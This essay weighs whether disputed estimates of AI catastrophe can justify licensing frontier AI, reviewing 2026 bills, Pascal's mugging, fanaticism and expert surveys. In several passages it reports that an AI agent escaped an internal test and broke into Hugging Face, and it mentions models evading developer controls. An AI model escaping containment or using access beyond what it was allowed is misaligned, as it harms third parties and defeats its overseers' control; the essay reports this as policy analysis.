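# Whether contested estimates of AI catastrophe can justify mandatory approval regimes

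## What is being proposed, and what is the objection?

An approval regime is a law that forbids an activity until a public body permits it. It is also called licensing or pre-market approval. Governments commonly regulate new medicines and nuclear reactors this way. Even if a company correctly believes its drug is safe, it cannot sell the drug until the regulator agrees. In 2026 some legislators and scientists asked for an approval regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their main fear is that such a system could cause a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. No AI system has caused one, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The dispute is therefore over whether a legislature may impose such a heavy burden on the basis of contested estimates.

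Under an approval regime, a developer cannot release an AI system until officials approve it, so the system stays unreleased if they do nothing. Most of the other measures that American lawmakers discussed in 2026 would let the developer release the system and leave the state to respond afterwards.

### Measures that stop short of approval

Disclosure duties are the lightest of these. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A disclosure duty alone leaves a developer free to release a model right after publishing an alarming report. Audits add outside inspection, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. But a developer that fails an audit can still release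 its model unless the law forbids it.

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a court or agency usually judges afterwards whether it did. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create grounds for holding developers and operators liable when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision) hack someone. Liability cannot fully cover the most extreme harms, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and human extinction would leave no one to sue.

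Other proposals would let the government stop a system already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it. An approval rule that applied only at release would not cover it either.

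### The proposals in December 2026

None of the federal bills described here has become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, contains the clearest approval regime among them. The Associated Press reported that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, nobody could deploy an advanced system without federal approval, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill as individuals. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress then sitting.

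The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which differs from an approval regime because no regulator could ever approve a banned system. Which systems would be banned, rather than subject to approval, depends on the definition of superintelligence. A summary of the proposal quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Crowell & Moring list the ability to accelerate AI research among the criteria, and a broad reading of that criterion might cover systems that companies already run.

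Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found modern neural-network research, wants something closer to drug licensing. In an interview published in the British press on November 3, he proposed that companies submit evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible damage to an international authority before marketing it. No government has created such a body. Libnanews contrasts the idea with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties do not amount to a marketing authorisation. The drug comparison is also imperfect because a general model has many uses and acquires new tools after release, so any approval would have to specify which version the examiners tested and under what conditions.

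The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead let developers go ahead until the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model's development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could then suspend or restrict that activity. The act would also require audits and incident reports, and it would license the auditing organisations, not the models. Trahan is now rewriting it. On November 19 she published an outline that would let states keep their own stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

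Senators have been negotiating separately. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the Senate draft combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. A power to block is close to an approval requirement, but becomes one only if the developer has to wait for the decision. The talks had stalled by late September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic counterpart in the talks, both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the November election. In late November Cruz still hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, as quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

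### How high to set the bar for blocking a model

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

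Critics thought officials could hardly ever meet that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He also objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative to blocking would work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable" in remarks collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He allowed that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weak shutdown power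 if they distrusted the president who would hold it. That worry is concrete for Anthropic, because Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". In the same statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the thresholds come from existing California law and conceded that it is probably time to re-evaluate them. Anthropic promised to rewrite only the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino offered no more than further dialogue on the burden of proof.

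Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's draft. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his November 30 essay, an outline rather than a bill, calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. It also calls for a power to stop training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards. He still rejects a pause or a ban. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, criticized the outline as too permissive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes them as arguing that regulators do not know how to determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case review could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, even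 a high probability of catastrophe would not justify this kind of approval, because it would not lower that probability.

The White House has rejected licensing outright. "There will not be an FDA for AI," Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times in July, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said a central agency would throw "sand in the gears" by making developers bring in lawyers before each release. Only weeks earlier, the same administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, so it objects more to a standing requirement to ask permission than to government power over releases.

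The Congress that sits from January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. President Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, well more than the Democrats hold. An approval regime therefore needs either substantial Republican support or for Trump to change his mind.

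### Probability, expected value and extinction

When a law uses words like "imminent" and "foreseeable", officials have to prove something about one particular model. An approval regime puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it applies to safe models as well as dangerous ones. It therefore has to be justified by an estimate about frontier models as a class.

An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes it will happen. An insurer can base its figure for house fires on a count of past fires, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% has no past catastrophes to count. Her figure means roughly that she would consider odds of 19 to 1 against it fair.

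Economists and decision theorists combine probabilities and stakes by calculating expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next ten years. The expected loss is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000, or 10,000 lives. An approval regime that cut the chance by a tenth would save 1,000 lives in expectation, and a legislator could weigh that against what the regime costs. Now suppose the danger is the extinction of all 8 billion people, with a chance of one in a million. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, which is close to the first figure even though the event is a thousand times less likely. If the calculation also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, the expected loss can still be large at much lower probabilities.

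Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so anyone with consistent estimates must consider catastrophe at least as likely as extinction, and may consider it much more likely. Legal thresholds can be set at far less harm than either. The threshold in the Anthropic draft is 50 deaths, and a law to prevent harm on that scale might be worth having whatever one thinks about extinction.

### The objection

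Critics say that the case for approval works like the extinction sum, with an enormous stake propping up a probability that could not carry the argument by itself. They call this Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's wager that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. Set out as premises, the objection runs:

1. An approval regime has large and certain costs. It delays or prevents useful systems, and it gives officials power over who may build them.
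2. The harms that AI has caused so far are not large enough to justify those costs, so the case for approval depends on the prospect of catastrophe.
3. The probability of catastrophe is either minute or a number with no basis in data or tested theory.
4. If the probability is minute, a legislature should not act on it merely because the harm on the other side of the multiplication is enormous.
5. If the number has no basis, it should not enter the calculation at all.
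6. So the prospect of catastrophe cannot justify an approval regime.

Krishnan's remark about sand in the gears is a version of premise 1. Premise 2 has some support. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed by early November involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A supporter of approval could reply that break-ins like the one at Hugging Face justify substantial regulation without any appeal to mass death, but that argument better supports audits and shutdown powers than a general prohibition.

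Premise 3 contains two conflicting objections. A critic who says the probability is too small is making an estimate and needs to justify it. Someone who objects that the number has no basis can't also call it small, except as a fallback argument that no honest number exists, but if one did, it would be tiny. The objections also need different answers. Better evidence that the risk is 5% would defeat the first but would not persuade someone who thinks all such figures are invented. President Trump's remark that an AI takeover is a "hoax" is a blunt version of the first objection.

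Defenders of approval have three replies. One is that the estimates are not small. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters have produced figures far above one in a million, and some insiders go much higher. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. He is one self-selected signatory, so his view shows that the belief exists inside the industry but is little evidence of how common it is. With this reply, defenders deny only the first half of premise 3.

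Another reply is that if governments already require permission for activities whose dangers are smaller or unmeasured, then premises 4 and 5 would condemn a good deal of ordinary regulation that the critics themselves accept. The remaining reply, aimed at premise 5, is that a legislature does not need an agreed estimate, because much of its job is to decide when people disagree. Defenders of this reply have to explain why disagreement among experts should permit a prohibition and not merely a duty to disclose.

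## When is an argument from a small probability Pascalian?

Pascal set out his wager in the *Pensées* (1670). If God exists, believers get eternal happiness and unbelievers get eternal suffering. If he doesn't, believers lose only some time and a few pleasures. Pascal treated the happiness as infinitely valuable, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. So belief has infinite expected value whether the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a billion. New evidence against God gives no reason to change the bet unless it reduces the probability to zero.

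In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben lists the standard objections to Pascal's wager: people can't simply decide to believe something, it may be wrong to believe for profit, it is unclear what an infinite gain would be, and there are many possible gods. The last objection matters most for AI. Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, imagines a God of Atheism who hides from the world and eternally tortures anyone who believes in him anyway. If that god has any positive probability, unbelief also offers an escape from infinite suffering, and the calculation no longer favours either choice.

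### Pascal's mugging

The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. With three arrows, the number is already a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The four-arrow number is far larger but still finite.

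Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, accepted that bigger threats deserve less belief, but argued that their probability falls more slowly than the stakes grow. Under a common formalisation of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so the stakes can grow enormously while the description barely lengthens. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain why refusing was right.

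In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at 1 in 10^16. The mugger then offers 10^18 days, so the expected gain is 10^18 × 1/10^16, or 100 happy days, in return for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

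The mugger chooses the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. If Pascal had said 1 in 10^30, the mugger could have offered 10^32 days and reached the same expected value. Critics of approval regimes suspect that extinction arguments work similarly, in that whenever someone lowers the probability, a supporter can compensate by counting more future people.

### Fanaticism and the price of rejecting it

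Decision theorists call the underlying principle fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed good outcome and any chance, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the guaranteed outcome. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the principle for disasters, where for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. A fanatical legislature would therefore accept any guaranteed loss to remove a tiny chance of a terrible enough event.

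Expected value reasoning leads to fanaticism whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize is better than a certain good worth 100 units if the prize is worth more than 100 trillion units. But if no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 times the certain good, a chance smaller than 1 in 1,000 can never be better. Utilitarians who count every life equally set no such limit, and many of their opponents don't either. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* lists averageism and pure egalitarianism among the theories that face the same problem.

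*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject, even though it seems absurd. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

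Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts all of them. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake has two options. The first is to say that the dying person should have refused one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, because it means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The second is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that every ticket is better than the one before it but the last is no better than the first, which few people find easy to believe.

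Timidity has its own odd results. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives, and a timid person holds that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. An engineer changes the mechanism so that, when triggered, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. That is clearly an improvement. She keeps making similar changes, each time multiplying the number saved when it works by ten and reducing the number saved when it malfunctions by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and a malfunction saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final version is better than the original, and the timid person was wrong.

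Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) goes further and defends the principle. He argues that people who reject it must either rank similar gambles inconsistently or reverse their rankings over absurdly small differences in probability. Their choices can also depend on things they cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas explain how this happens if value has a ceiling. If many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe might already be close to the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost nothing to its value.

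Philosophers have not settled the matter. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defended the Egypt argument against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Beckstead and Thomas also find serious problems with accepting fanaticism. A fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite good, as in Pascal's wager. So a critic who rejects fanaticism faces real difficulties, but supporters of a law would be unwise to rest it on such a disputed principle if they can avoid it.

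### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Many people would rather ignore very small chances. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and Beckstead and Thomas name Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as its recent defenders. The first difficulty is choosing a threshold. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, reports that the Marquis de Condorcet put it around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and Monton at 5 in 10^16. Condorcet's figure is 20 billion times Monton's. We would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction under Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's.

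The threshold rule also needs to specify what counts as one outcome. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with probability one half. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. A person who applies the threshold to each way separately ignores them all and concludes that the offer is worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of the range, using those only to break ties. They think even this version leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

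The more practical problem for regulation is that small risks add up. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates very roughly that stepping into a road once without looking carries an 8-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who did this daily for 70 years, or about 25,000 times, would have close to a one in five chance of injury. Yet if she ignored risks below 1 in 100,000, she would not bother to look on any particular day. An agency could likewise dismiss each safety check on an AI model as negligible even when the checks together made a large difference.

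Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more modest proposal, about evidence instead of choice. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable event. Nobody's evidence can distinguish a 1 in 10^16 chance that the mugger is honest from a 1 in 10^25 chance. In some such cases it is reasonable to round down to zero, because the evidence does not support any particular number. This avoids a universal cut-off and still allows for tiny probabilities that good data support.

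### Four questions to ask

These cases suggest four questions for deciding whether an argument is Pascalian:

1. Is the probability minute? Lewis suggests one in a million as a cautious line, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size and nobody thinks they are being fooled.
2. Is the stake unbounded, so that whoever makes the argument can always raise it to make up for a lower probability?
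3. Does any evidence bear on the claim?
4. Is there an equally good argument for doing the opposite?

An argument with a minute probability and an unbounded stake depends on fanaticism. An argument with no evidence behind it, or with an equally good argument against it, has a more serious problem, because even a convinced fanatic could not tell which choice had the higher expected value and so could not act on it.

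| Case | Minute probability? | Unbounded stake? | Evidence? | Equally good opposite argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger | Yes | Yes | None worth the name | Yes |
| A black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider | Yes | Only if all future generations count | Strong evidence against it | Yes, and just as speculative |
| A planet-killing asteroid | Yes | Only if all future generations count | Strong | No |
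| AI catastrophe | Not on the estimates that supporters cite | Only if all future generations count | Indirect and disputed | Disputed |

The mugger's argument fails on every count. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" solution, in which Pascal also considers unseen benefactors who might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. He has no more reason to believe in the mugger's reward than in theirs. The mugger's promise may be slight evidence that he will keep it, but he also has an obvious motive to lie.

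In 2008 Otto Rössler, a German chemist, sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, because he feared that its new collider might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben notes that most physicists dismissed this as extremely unlikely, but none of them declared it impossible. By the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, that remaining possibility would have been enough to stop the experiment.

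But some of physicists' reassurances about earlier colliders were poor. In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined the risk assessments for "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that might set off a runaway reaction. One assessment put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 2 in 100,000. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that this bound allows for about 100,000 expected deaths. Including future generations, he put the figure very roughly at 10 trillion. The true chance may have been far below the upper bound, but the assessors had not shown that the risk was acceptably small, as they thought they had.

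Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them at higher energies than the collider can produce, and those bodies are still there. Physicists could cite this evidence against Rössler's claim, so they did not need to invoke Pascal to reject it. Kent now thinks that before anyone acts on a product of probability and impact, they should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and should look for rival hypotheses with equally large products. The mugger's promise would fail all three checks.

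An argument can rest on a very small probability without being Pascalian, as the case for asteroid defense shows. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 to 8,000 lives a century, which justifies some spending on telescopes and occasional tests of deflection methods. Past impacts and sky surveys support the numbers, and nobody has an equally good argument that watching for asteroids makes an impact more likely.

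AI catastrophe is harder to classify. Some evidence is relevant, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which showed that agents can get out of a test and attack another company. But such an incident is better evidence of whether developers can contain their systems than of whether those systems could kill billions of people.

Leben gives an argument for the opposite action, building AI. He first accepts a frankly Pascalian case against it, in which any plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. He then adds the possibility that humanity will need superintelligent AI to survive some other threat. If that is plausible too, each choice carries a chance of infinite loss, the two cancel, and ordinary benefits such as ending disease tip the choice towards building AI. But the cancellation depends on the losses being infinite. If they are finite, a 0.1% chance of extinction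 from lacking AI would not cancel a 5% chance of extinction from building it. An approval regime also need not block AI permanently. Leben's second catastrophe therefore counts against such a regime only if delaying AI by some years, or refusing unsafe models, would make that catastrophe substantially more likely.

### The reply that the probabilities are not small

Defenders of AI regulation usually answer the Pascalian charge by arguing that the estimated probabilities are not tiny. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody argued that the stakes made up for a chance of one in a sextillion. Brennan, if forced to give a figure, would say about 1%. That is roughly the share of Americans in prison at any given time, and people often reason about chances of that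 size.

These respondents are not a random sample, since many of them took their jobs because they already believed the danger was high. Brennan admits worrying about groupthink among them. But surveys of AI researchers in general have also had medians of at least one percent, so the reply does not depend on this group alone.

Lewis makes the same reply with examples of much smaller probabilities. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash in well under one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, and passengers are glad that they do. Airlines may spend too much on this training, but if so, the reason is that its costs exceed its benefits, not that the probability is too small to consider. Someone who puts AI risk at 1 in 1,000 has a weaker case for regulation than someone who puts it at 1 in 10,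 but neither argument is Pascalian.

A sceptic can reply that the mugger's offer was Pascalian because its probability was made up, and that a person can invent "10%" as easily as "one in a quadrillion". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made part of this case in a comment on Lewis's post. He argued that a well-supported probability is not Pascalian however small it is, and said he would happily act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction if good astronomical models produced it. He applied the term to probabilities that people more or less make up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but he exempted any that are not ridiculously tiny. The sceptic drops that exemption and counts an unsupported 10% as Pascalian too.

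Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority), explains why the source of a probability matters. He objects to what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a writer admits that the evidence for a dramatic claim is inconclusive, gives it a 1% chance anyway, and argues that the stakes are high enough for even that chance to matter. But anyone can invent other dramatic claims, such as Thorstad's example of a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Countless such claims can't all be true together, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad therefore thinks that a strong claim about the future starts with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to assign it 1% has to argue for that number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor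 make a similar complaint about the AI estimates in particular.

Chappell replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He said that to rule out high stakes, a critic must show that the dangerous scenario is vanishingly unlikely, which "inconclusive" evidence does not do. He also denied that the invented futures are remotely as credible as the claims he was defending. Chappell has a point about the logic, but Thorstad is still right that it does not supply the 1%. Thorstad mainly objects, though, to a chain of claims about the next million years or more, including a sharp and permanent fall in the risk of extinction. Someone who fears a catastrophe in the next 20 years needs far fewer of those claims.

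Lewis prefers to handle weak evidence by adjusting the probability. A person who finds the AI story outlandish might cut an expert's 10% by a factor of 100 and then take the resulting 0.1% seriously, since it is still 1,000 times his one-in-a-million threshold. The sceptic can answer that nobody knows whether the right factor is 100 or 100 million. That is a fair objection, but it concerns the quality of the estimates, and the word "Pascalian" adds little to it. An estimate with no basis could also be too low, so this objection, unlike the claim that the risk is minute, gives no assurance that doing nothing is safe.

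### The chance that one law makes the difference

Even if the chance of catastrophe is not minute, the chance that any one action prevents it might be. A commenter on Lewis's post raised this worry, as did a commenter on Brennan's who works in AI safety. Both had in mind an individual choosing a career or a cause. A single researcher among thousands might have only a few chances in a million of averting a disaster, even if the disaster is quite likely.

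For a mandatory approval regime, the relevant figure is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, which is the baseline probability multiplied by the regime's effect. The baseline is the chance of catastrophe in a stated period if no approval regime is adopted. The effect is the proportion by which approval lowers that chance, compared with the next-best measure. If the baseline is 5% and the effect is one tenth, the regime has a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, or 1 in 200. If the baseline is 1% and the effect is one hundredth, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

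So for a legislature, the objection applies again only if the law would barely reduce the risk. With a baseline risk of 5%, the law would have to reduce that risk by less than one part in 50,000 for the product to fall below one in a million, and a law that weak would not be worth passing anyway. A campaigner whose donation has a tiny chance of getting the bill through Congress faces much longer odds, which gives her a reason to think about where her money goes. But Congress can enact the whole law, so her odds don't justify it in treating the law's benefits as negligible.

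The sceptic's complaint about evidence applies again, and more strongly, to how much an approval regime lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Estimating this takes several more guesses, and Thorstad warns that repeated guesses of this kind quickly reduce a probability by orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the law survives in a usable form, a one-fifth chance that examiners would recognise a dangerous model, and a one-fifth chance that refusing approval would stop anyone else from building it. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 5%, the chance that the law prevents it is then 0.1%. That is a large reduction, but 0.1% is still far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

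The last two guesses could also be far too optimistic. If examiners cannot recognise dangerous models at all, as Westover and Sheffield fear, approval would have almost no effect. It could even increase the danger, for example by pushing development towards less careful builders or by giving the public false confidence. Someone who thinks this is as likely as the hoped-for benefit has an equally good argument against requiring approval, so for her the case for approval fails whatever the baseline probability is.

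### Counting only people now alive

Whether the stake is unbounded depends largely on whose lives the argument counts. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the argument counts only them, its supporters cannot respond to a lower probability by raising the stake above that number.

Counting future generations removes that ceiling in practice. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who considers an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 happy people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. The expected number of people is then 10^48, so lowering the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10^20 would add 10^28 expected lives. If the calculation counts only people now alive, the same reduction saves less than a billionth of one life in expectation. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, turns this kind of reasoning into a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks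 Pascal for a pint. The stranger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action might affect it, so he doesn't need magic.

An argument can give weight to future people without being Pascalian. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, counting future generations makes an already serious danger more serious. The argument becomes Pascalian when the probability is so low that the case for the law depends entirely on those generations. A legislator can check for this by leaving them out and seeing whether the law still looks worthwhile.

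Some arguments written with the far future in mind pass this check. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Their figure is a judgment, not a measurement, so the doubts about evidence fully apply to it. But the conclusion does not depend on counting future people, and it would fail if the probability turned out to be tiny. With a baseline probability of one in a billion, a regime that cut the risk by a tenth would save less than one life in expectation.

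## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Researchers have gathered estimates of AI catastrophe mainly by emailing surveys to thousands of AI researchers or by recruiting smaller panels, which usually include superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Median estimates for this century run from about 0.1% to 20%. The range is wide partly because the organisers asked different people and partly because they asked about different events.

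### AI Impacts' newest survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

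In its main question, AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents received other versions of the question. Across all three versions, there were 1,489 answers, of which 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%.

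The question set no deadline, so one respondent could have been thinking of 2035 and another of 2500. It also covered permanent human powerlessness as well as extinction, so the replies can't be used to work out how much of the 10% median is extinction. But Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, described the median on television as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", as quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

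AI Impacts thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented in its survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026. The researchers were divided on whether AI should slow down. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

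### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Wave 2* (2025), FRI surveyed 277 experts (97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's experts are a much more mixed group than the published AI researchers that AI Impacts surveys.

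Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

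| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Calculating a single figure from this table also requires a probability for each scenario. FRI originally said that respondents in an earlier wave gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. It corrected this wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that it misreported the answers. If those weights are still roughly right, there is a 49% chance of progress in between, where the risk by 2100 presumably lies between 2% and 10%. The overall risk is then between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions don't strictly combine in this way.

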